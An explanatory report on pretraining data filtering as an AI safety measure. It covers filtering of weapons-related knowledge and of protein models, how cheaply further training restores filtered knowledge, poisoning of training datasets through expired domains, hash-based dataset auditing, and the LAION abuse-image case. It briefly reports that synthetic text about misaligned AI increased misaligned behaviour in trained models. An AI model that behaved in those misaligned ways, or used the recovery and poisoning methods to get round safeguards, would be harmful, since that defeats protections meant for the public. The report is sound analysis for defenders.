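*Beyond Safe Data* tested a related method that adds regular safety reflections to pretraining text. The method reduced the attack success rate immediately after pretraining from 9.89 to 2.92 percent, and a variant reduced it to 1.01 percent. The test used prompts released by SafeLM's developers, whose own standard model had a rate of 44.1 percent on them. The starting rates differ too much for the two sets of results to show which method works better.

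### The case against simple removal

Removing toxic text may make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from the forum 4chan to a fixed amount of text from C4. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent, in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models with about a billion weights each on every mix.

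Their theory concerns how a network represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activations, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

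Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, which makes the model worse at medical text. In a tiny network that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected that adding toxic text to the training data would do the same for toxicity.

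The results of the larger experiment fit this theory. Simple classifiers identified toxic text from the network's activations slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan. Without any correction, more 4chan text made the model's output more toxic. When the researchers steered the model by shifting its activations along the toxicity direction as it generated text, the output became less toxic as the share of 4chan text grew, up to a point, and then more toxic again. They describe a 25 percent share as exaggerated and do not recommend it.

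The experiment is small, with at most 25.7 billion training tokens, about a twentieth of the amount in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text fixed, the model with the most 4chan also trained on 28 percent more text than the model with none, which could account for part of the improvement in recognizing toxicity. The benefit also depends on the developer correcting the model afterward. A developer may want a model to recognize abusive language but has much less reason to teach it how to make a weapon.

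Research on image models gives a different reason not to rely on removal alone. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as those showing violence or nudity. They generated 10,000 images with each trained model, nine-tenths of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures.

| Unsafe share of about 8 million training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
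|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output without measurable loss of image quality, but a model trained on no flagged images still produced many unsafe ones. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of each model's images were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues describe the second row as a 17-fold amplification of the unsafe data. That description is misleading, because the model trained without unsafe data already produced 16.6 percent unsafe images, and including the unsafe data added only about 4 percentage points.

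The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, training on a dataset of 8 million led to 20.6 percent unsafe output, and training on a dataset of 1 million led to 26.2 percent. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share made almost no difference.

Unsafe training images that the classifiers missed explain only part of the remaining unsafe output. When the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7 percent of the total, the unsafe share of output fell only to 13.6 percent. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with a safety-trained version lowered it to 9.6 percent. The researchers suspect that the generator combines harmless elements into unsafe pictures. A model that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid may be able to draw a stabbing. As with SafeLM, later training on safe data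 weakened the protection, raising the unsafe share by 8.7 percentage points for the model with no unsafe training images.

Each reduction in the unsafe share of the training data made the image generator safer, whereas SafeLM's developers got more harmful answers after strict filtering. Refusal training may explain the difference. A chat model learns to decline harmful requests, which it must first recognize, while this image generator had no such training. The 4chan experiment is consistent with that explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

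The evidence that filtering worsens conduct is limited and rests mainly on the five-point increase in SafeLM's ablation. Sam and colleagues come from the same research group as SafeLM and used the same safety datasets. Their safe-only model did worse than models that also trained on refusals and rewritten text, but this is better evidence that adding such material helps than that removing documents does harm. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the smaller filtered model scored slightly higher on the constitution test than the unchanged one (30 percent compared with 26, where guessing would give 25).

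Developers who want to change how a model behaves have better reason to add refusals or reflections to the training data than to rely on deleting flagged documents alone. The case for deletion is stronger when the documents contain dangerous instructions, because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply it even when it complies with a request.

### Documents about AI itself

Some text may affect a model's behaviour without containing anything a safety classifier would normally flag. The web has many stories, essays and research papers about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and a model trained to act as an AI assistant might draw on these descriptions in its own behaviour.

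Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights with varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human intentions, notably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later tuning weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

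The experiment supports a causal link, because the researchers controlled how much of this text the models received. It does not show how much the AI stories already on the web contribute, since the added documents were synthetic and the researchers increased their frequency. A model may also score lower partly because it learned how people describe a well-behaved AI, which is easier than behaving well in an unfamiliar situation.

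*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes a different criticism, that adding text about aligned AI shapes a model's expectations but never demonstrates the desired assistant's behavior during pretraining, so the assistant still takes shape only in later tuning. The paper's reflections are meant to supply that demonstration, but its own gains on the dilemmas also depended on matching the later tuning to the pretraining text.

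The fall from 45 to 9 percent that Tice and colleagues reported came from adding documents, so their results do not imply that developers should delete discussions of AI risk. Deletion would also remove material that a model needs to answer questions about AI safety.

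## Does filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and does it last?

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still know how, and anyone who can change its weights can train the refusals away. Filtering the training data is an attempt to keep the model from learning such knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better on knowledge than on behavior. A fact about a particular virus is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents can remove the fact. Toxicity, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. They tested the broadly filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, which did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, though the two projects also differed in model size and filter.

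### What WMDP measures

Asking a model for real weapon designs would be dangerous, so researchers test it on related knowledge. The most common test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of four-choice questions written by specialists. One biology question is which viral vector, a modified virus that carries genes into cells, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer is useful in gene therapy and harmless on its own. The test is based on the assumption that a model lacking such facts also lacks the dangerous ones closely related to them.

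A model can also score well without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and the software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever presenting the choices together.

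A lower WMDP score is good evidence that a model knows less about the science surrounding weapons, but weaker evidence that it is less dangerous. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that may also require interpreting images or using software tools, which WMDP does not test. Some studies measure more directly how much a model helps people. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-specialists wrote attack plans and 67 specialists judged them, though the specialists could only estimate whether a plan would work.

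### Anthropic's result

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They measured both figures from the 25 percent that guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over random guessing was 33 percent smaller than the unfiltered model's, which is the "33% relative" drop that Anthropic reports. Raw accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. The relative figure is a better measure of lost knowledge because a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the models guessed at random whenever they lacked the answer, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6 percent of the questions without guessing and the filtered one 7.7 percent.

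The drop is large compared with the reported margins of ±0.4 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge that the experiment cannot show how much filtering would remove from a model with more. The 33 percent also depends on the assumption that a model without knowledge scores 25 percent. If shortcuts such as answer length had added 3 points to both models' scores, the loss of knowledge would have been 51 percent (2.9 / 5.7). On the other hand, choosing the threshold by its results could make the filter look slightly better than it is.

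Useful abilities did not drop significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge, and they recommend that future work test this.

### Filtering a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which was enough for the unfiltered model to pass 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology questions. Their strongest filter used only the blocklist, without the classifier, and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. To keep the number of training tokens equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

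When the software scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice questions. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal activations. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, so filtering was not clearly better at suppressing knowledge until the researchers trained the models further.

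Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard in a model whose weights are public. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on scientific papers related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as tamper-resistant as models with the existing safeguards.

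Even training on harmless text can weaken a safeguard, as it did with SafeLM. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that trains a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

The blocklist, the further-training text and the test questions all came from the WMDP project, so the filter was well matched to the test. It might do worse on dangerous biological knowledge that the project's specialists did not consider.

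O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the midtraining data, using a language model to rewrite the scientific papers with errors. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the slow recovery comes from the missing information. In short training runs on the same released models, they could make the filtered model learn about as fast as the unfiltered one, or make the unfiltered one learn more slowly, without changing what either model knew at the start. They also argue mathematically that removing information does not by itself limit how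 fast a model can relearn it.

These runs lasted only a few hundred steps, compared with 10,000 in the original experiment. The filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one on the questions used for training, but it answered 54 percent of new ones correctly, compared with 60 percent for the unfiltered model. The results are a good reason to doubt that filtering guarantees slow recovery, but they do not show that filtering has no effect.

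### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of scientific papers. In the "closed-book" version, the model received only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also received the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because filtering had left their general ability to read and reason intact.

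A model connected to a search engine could find such text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact on a public page, but less so if the model can combine many papers that a beginner could not follow.

Models with circuit breaking did much worse on the open-book questions, whether or not their training data had been filtered, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination withstood further training followed by open-book questions.

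This limit can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give trusted researchers the filtered model with access to a database of sensitive papers, and give other users the same model without the database.

### Filtering tokens

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous passage wastes the rest. Keeping it can be risky, because models learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. If the invented pool page included a sentence about treating chlorine burns, a filter for medical text could hide that sentence and keep the advice on pool care.

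They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping neighboring subjects, especially biology. Their classifier considers the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. One version of the filter uses loss masking, so the model still reads the medical tokens. The stronger version replaces them with a neutral marker.

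Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need one 7,000th of the filtered model's compute if the filter replaced tokens, and about one 30th if it removed whole documents.

Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million weights, and a 30-fold reduction corresponds to one with about 330 million. The 21-million-weight model is smaller than any they trained, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a fitted line beyond the data. Token filtering clearly has an advantage, but exactly how large it is remains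 uncertain.

Other tests confirmed the loss. After tuning, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The token-filtered model often gave wrong or incoherent answers to common health questions. It lost a little ability in biology but none in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford also deliberately switched some of the labels, and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can partly compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, because larger models can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Filtering can therefore work with noisy labels if the developer has enough compute to train a larger model and accepts some loss on other subjects.

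Token classifiers also performed better with poor training labels. When Rathi and Radford trained strong classifiers on labels from weak ones, the token classifier outperformed its weak teacher, but the document classifier did worse than its own. This matters for subjects where few experts are available to label examples.

They then compared tamper resistance with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. At the largest size, undoing token replacement took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but over a different method and in a narrower subject. A broad subject such as medicine may be harder to filter by document, because it also comes up in news stories, biographies and biology lessons.

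In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a way to strengthen document filtering. They removed medical documents making up 20 percent of the corpus, then used some of them in an extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting those documents. A model with about a billion weights and filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model's predictions. With the extra steps, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

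The model got only slightly worse at predicting general text, but its biology answers got worse by somewhat more than with filtering alone. 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data.

### Protein and genome models

Biologists also use models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and a genome model does something similar with DNA. These models can help design medicines, but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Their developers often release the weights, so people can run the models without the safeguards of an online service.

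Two well-known developers have excluded viral data for this reason. One trained ESM3-open, a protein model, without a large set of viral proteins. The other trained Evo 2, a genome model, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

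To measure how long the effect of filtering lasts, researchers need an unfiltered model that is otherwise the same. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of an earlier model, ESM-2. They trained some on all the proteins and others on data with viral proteins removed. The removed sets ranged from the proteins of human-infecting viruses alone to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

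Filtering out viral proteins limited performance mainly on those proteins, and its effect grew with model size. One test correlates a model's ranking of mutation effects with laboratory results, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered training data, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed. On other proteins, the two gains were almost the same (0.232 and 0.231).

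Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted best. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest filtered model's mutation predictions got worse. The average for all viruses therefore overstates the protection that filtering gives against many of them.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral families they had removed. This restored performance at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The recovered models predicted non-viral proteins slightly worse, a small loss compared with the gain on viral ones.

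Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that some of the ability missing from Evo 2 also returns quickly. They trained a version with 7 billion weights on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. For a held-back species with close relatives in the new training data, less than one GPU-hour of training brought the model's predictions to the level it reached on harmless sequences from its original training. For more distantly related viruses, much longer training helped little or not at all.

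Withholding a single species therefore gives little protection if its relatives are available. But Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with, so they could not measure what share of the lost ability came back. None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone make a working virus.

### Why a stronger safeguard can still be cheap to undo

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than $100. They estimate that one full training run would take about 10 hours on an H200 GPU, or roughly $50 at $5 an hour. They assume the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a language model.

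The cost estimate also depends on how one reads the original experiment. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an amount their models resisted. If recovery was still incomplete at the end of the run, undoing the safeguard would cost more, but doubling the length of the run would add only about 50 dollars.

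At that price, 10,000 steps cost about 50 dollars and 300 steps cost about 1.50. A safeguard that lasts for 10,000 steps is more than 30 times as durable as one that fails after 300, but almost anyone who can rent a GPU can afford to run either number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

Recovery takes little compute because the filtered model can already read scientific prose and knows general biology. Further training only has to supply the missing knowledge. The 305 million tokens amount to 0.06 percent of the model's original training text. For the largest protein model, recovery took less than half a percent of its pretraining compute, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

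For language models, data may be the larger cost. O'Brien and colleagues report that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and estimate that a suitable training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands. Real weapons knowledge may be harder to collect than these harmless stand-ins. The protein models lack this protection because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

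Research on unlearning also suggests that access to the data matters most. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models eventually recovered the knowledge after every unlearning method tested. Training on the forgotten examples restored far more than training on indirect substitutes. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that their models needed data from a viral family to make good predictions about that family. Filtering should therefore work best when the removed material is hard to obtain elsewhere.

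Published measures of durability differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because researchers define recovery differently.

| Study | What the filter removed | Measure of recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Answers to test questions | Resistance reported up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Prediction of medical papers | Recovery after 0.10 million tokens |
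| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Prediction of viral proteins | Recovery within 1.4 billion tokens |

Glarou and Jaggi's figure is probably so low because of how they measured recovery. Their unfiltered model trained on educational web pages, so the style of medical papers was unfamiliar to it. A filtered model that trains briefly on such papers can learn their style and vocabulary, and may match the unfiltered model's predictions before it has learned as much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' test questions depend more on particular facts. The protein models' tokens are mostly single amino acids, so their token count can't be compared with the other two.

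### Larger models

Several studies have found that filtering reduces a model's knowledge of the removed subject more as models grow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found this trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. An unfiltered model learns more about every subject as it grows, while a filtered one has little material on the removed subject to learn from.

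Roland and colleagues also developed an alternative for developers who want both a restricted and an unrestricted version of a model. During pretraining, they add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the network only part of the time. Deleting the module later removes most of the model's ability in that subject, and the result closely resembles a model trained on filtered data. A developer offering five versions needs one training run instead of five. The restricted versions resisted further training about as well as filtered models did, but the test used only about half a million tokens.

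It is less clear whether filtering is also harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to recover, as a share of their pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. Part of the disagreement arises because the larger language models were trained on more text, while the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data. Glarou and Jaggi found that undoing filtering alone took 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model and 0.10 million for the largest. But each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the total compute rose about sevenfold.

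The protein results are not enough to determine how much recovery would cost in a much larger model. The compute needed rose 9- to 16-fold from 150 million to 650 million weights, but only 3- to 6-fold from 650 million to 3 billion, a similar increase in size. Recovering the filtered knowledge in a protein model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost up to about 8,000 dollars if the cost grew in proportion to size, or up to about 800,000 dollars if it grew with the square of size. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so their data do not strongly favor either projection.

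Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized. The largest of the other language models in these experiments has 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is less capable than other open models of that size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

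## What do manifests and hashes prove about a dataset?

An outsider checking whether a developer filtered its data has to start from the developer's records. The kind of manifest largely determines what those records can establish.

| Kind of manifest | What each row contains | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| List of web addresses | An address, often with a caption or score | Which pages the publisher chose |
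| List of files with checksums | A file name and the file's hash | Whether a downloaded file is unchanged |
| Table of documents | The source, hash and labels of one document | Whether the stated classifier gives the same labels |

A manifest that lists addresses without the content takes up the least space and avoids distributing other people's work. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons publishers release datasets this way. Five billion images, for example, would take up several hundred terabytes.

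### Pages that change after vetting

If a manifest contains only the address and safety score of the invented pool page, anyone who later trains on the page has to download it again. By then its owner may have rewritten it, or the domain may have expired and a new owner may have put something else there, but the manifest will still list the old page's score.

Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this. Each of ten public image datasets included addresses on expired domains that anyone could buy, and a buyer could have chosen what later users downloaded from those addresses. They knew of no real attack of this kind, and they warned the maintainers.

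A stored hash reveals such a change. The publisher computes the hash when it vets the page and adds it to the row. A download program later computes the hash of the page it receives and discards the page if the two hashes differ. This works only if the program makes the comparison. Two of the ten datasets already included hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could check them. After the warning, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download program.

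The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website compressing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on exact matches would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image is resized or compressed, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can alter an image so that its perceptual hash still matches, so perceptual hashes give little protection against deliberate substitution.

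Publishers can avoid the problem by distributing the content itself, as Common Crawl does with its snapshots and Ettinger and colleagues did with Dolma 3. The hash is then of a stored copy that website owners can't change. But if someone vandalizes a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the vandalism stays in the copy after editors have fixed the article, and the copy's hash is still valid. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before release so that corrections could be included. They estimated that editors of English Wikipedia reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day.

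### One hash for a whole dataset

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the documents in a dataset into one. A developer can publish that hash to commit to the dataset without releasing the documents or their individual hashes.

For example, a developer with a dataset of eight documents first computes the hash of each, *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then joins *h*₁ and *h*₂ and hashes the result to get *h*₁₂, and does the same with the other pairs to get *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. Hashing these in pairs gives *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives a single hash called the root, which the developer publishes.

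If the pool page is document 3, the developer can later prove that it belongs to the dataset by supplying three hashes.

| The checker starts with | The developer supplies | The checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| The pool page | Nothing | *h*₃ |
| *h*₃ | *h*₄ | *h*₃₄ |
| *h*₃₄ | *h*₁₂ | *h*₁₂₃₄ |
| *h*₁₂₃₄ | *h*₅₆₇₈ | The root |

If the result equals the published root, the page is in the dataset. To fake the proof, the developer would have to find a different input with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to do that.

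Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁸ is about 268 million and 2²⁹ about 537 million, the proof for a dataset of 500 million documents needs 29 hashes, or 928 bytes at 32 bytes each. A full list of the documents' hashes would take 16 gigabytes.

The proof does reveal a little about other documents. It contains *h*₄, so anyone who guesses the exact text of document 4 can hash the guess and confirm it. Adding a secret random number to each document before hashing prevents this.

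In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose Merkle trees for markets in training data. When a level of their tree has an odd number of hashes, they duplicate the last one, so a dataset of three documents has the same root as one with those three plus a second copy of the third. The developer should therefore publish the number of documents along with the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* also cautions that such records establish only integrity, so the proofs would work just as well if the developer had made up the safety scores.

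The developer must also publish the root and use the same one for everyone. Otherwise, it could privately give an auditor one root and a customer another. Carlini and colleagues recommend public logs of what dataset maintainers distribute, modeled on the logs that record website security certificates, so that users can notice if they have received different versions.

### Edited copies and missing documents

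Removing one comma from the pool page changes its hash, so a search for the original hash will miss the edited copy. To find that copy, you have to compare the text itself, with a method such as MinHash.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of access in which an outsider submits a document and learns only whether it is in the dataset. The paper notes that this works better for long, distinctive text, because it is hard to define how much two documents must overlap to count as the same. A developer could also let people search for phrases or approximate matches, though many matches for a common phrase would be coincidental.

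Proving that a document is absent is harder than proving that it is present. The Merkle proof above only has to show one position in the tree, but a proof of absence has to account for every position. One solution is to sort the documents by hash before building the tree. The developer can then supply proofs for two neighboring documents whose hashes fall just below and just above the pool page's. If the tree is sorted correctly, the pool page would have to be between them, so it is not in the tree.

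For 500 million documents, the two proofs need at most 58 hashes. But the checker must be sure the whole tree is sorted, so someone has to inspect all 500 million hashes. This simple method also fails when secret random numbers are used, because the checker can no longer work out where the pool page would belong.

Even then, the proof covers only one exact sequence of bytes. To prove that a dataset contains no instructions for making a poison, a developer would have to rule out every possible wording. Shen and colleagues find the same asymmetry when checking disclosures about training data. If a developer names a document, a checker can look for evidence that the model trained on it, but it is very difficult to establish that the developer named everything when the checker does not know what else to look for.

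### Checking a safety claim with a sample

Suppose a developer claims that no document in its corpus of 500 million scores 3 or more under version 2.1 of its safety classifier. An auditor can test this claim if the developer publishes the classifier, its version, the threshold and exactly how it divides text into chunks. The developer should also publish a Merkle root for the corpus.

The auditor then picks 3,000 positions at random. The root must already be public, or the developer could replace the documents at those positions. The developer sends the 3,000 documents with their Merkle proofs, which come to less than 3 megabytes. The auditor checks the proofs and runs the classifier on every document. Any document the developer refuses to send should count as a failure. Scores very close to the threshold may need some tolerance, since different hardware can round slightly differently.

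If a share *p* of the corpus fails the test, the chance that all 3,000 random documents pass is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.1 percent of the corpus fails. In a corpus of 500 million documents, that would allow up to about 500,000 failures. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

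| Documents rescored, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Documents in a corpus of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 500 |

One failure among the 3,000 would disprove the claim that no document fails and raise the upper bound to about 0.16 percent, or 790,000 documents.

One H100 could label 3,000 documents in under two minutes at the speed reported for the largest *propella-1* model. Labelling all 500 million would take about 5,150 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models. A well-funded auditor could afford that, and it would eliminate sampling error, but the developer would have to hand over the entire corpus.

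A classifier that misses a quarter of harmful pages, as SafeLM's combined scorer did in its developers' test, will miss the same pages when the auditor uses it to rescore the data. The auditor can have people or a stronger model read the sample too, but a small sample is unlikely to include the rarest harms. Publishing the classifier also lets people test whether their harmful text would get past it.

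### LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows what outsiders can find with a public manifest. The nonprofit LAION released this list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started with about 50 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl and removed around 90 percent of them because the caption did not match the image closely enough.

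Each remaining row contains an identifier, the image's address, caption and size, and a score for how well the image and caption match. It also has scores between 0 and 1 for sexual content and for watermarks. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal images, but they only tagged those that might be offensive, so that others could study filtering and make their own choices. They tagged about 3 percent of the images for sexual content. They warned that their classifiers were imperfect and strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

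In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material, using two kinds of hash matching, classifiers and a search for similar images (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). He found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

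That is about one suspected image in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 3,000 rows would have had less than a 0.2 percent chance of including any. Thiel instead began with the addresses that LAION's classifier had rated unsafe and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing service for identifying known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully view such material, checked the matches. LAION's scores had not kept these images out of the dataset, but they made the search practical. Thiel's report calls the result a significant undercount, because hash databases are incomplete, many links were dead and the classifier was not fully accurate.

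LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, but other people already had copies. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data. Publishing a corrected list is also risky because, as 404 Media points out, anyone with both versions could compare them and find the addresses of the abuse images.

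LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset, in August 2024. To make it, LAION (2024) compared hashes of the images and addresses in the original with hashes from three sources.

| Source | Hashes supplied | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. It does not explain the difference, but links that matched more than one source would account for it. LAION did not have to open any links to find the illegal images, because it already had hashes of the images in its dataset. It had computed them in early 2023 to detect altered images, in response to the research by Carlini and colleagues.

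To avoid revealing the 2,236 abuse links, LAION removed many others at the same time. The main version leaves out about 65 million pairs that score above 0.95 for sexual content and contain suspicious keywords. The abuse links are therefore about one in 29,000 of the removed pairs. A stricter version uses a threshold of 0.45 and leaves out about 176 million pairs. People with old copies can delete everything that is missing from the new list.

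LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original, but the removals it describes explain at most 176 million of the missing pairs. Comparing the lists for the two versions would show which rows are missing, and a manifest that kept a row for each removed item could also record why it was removed.

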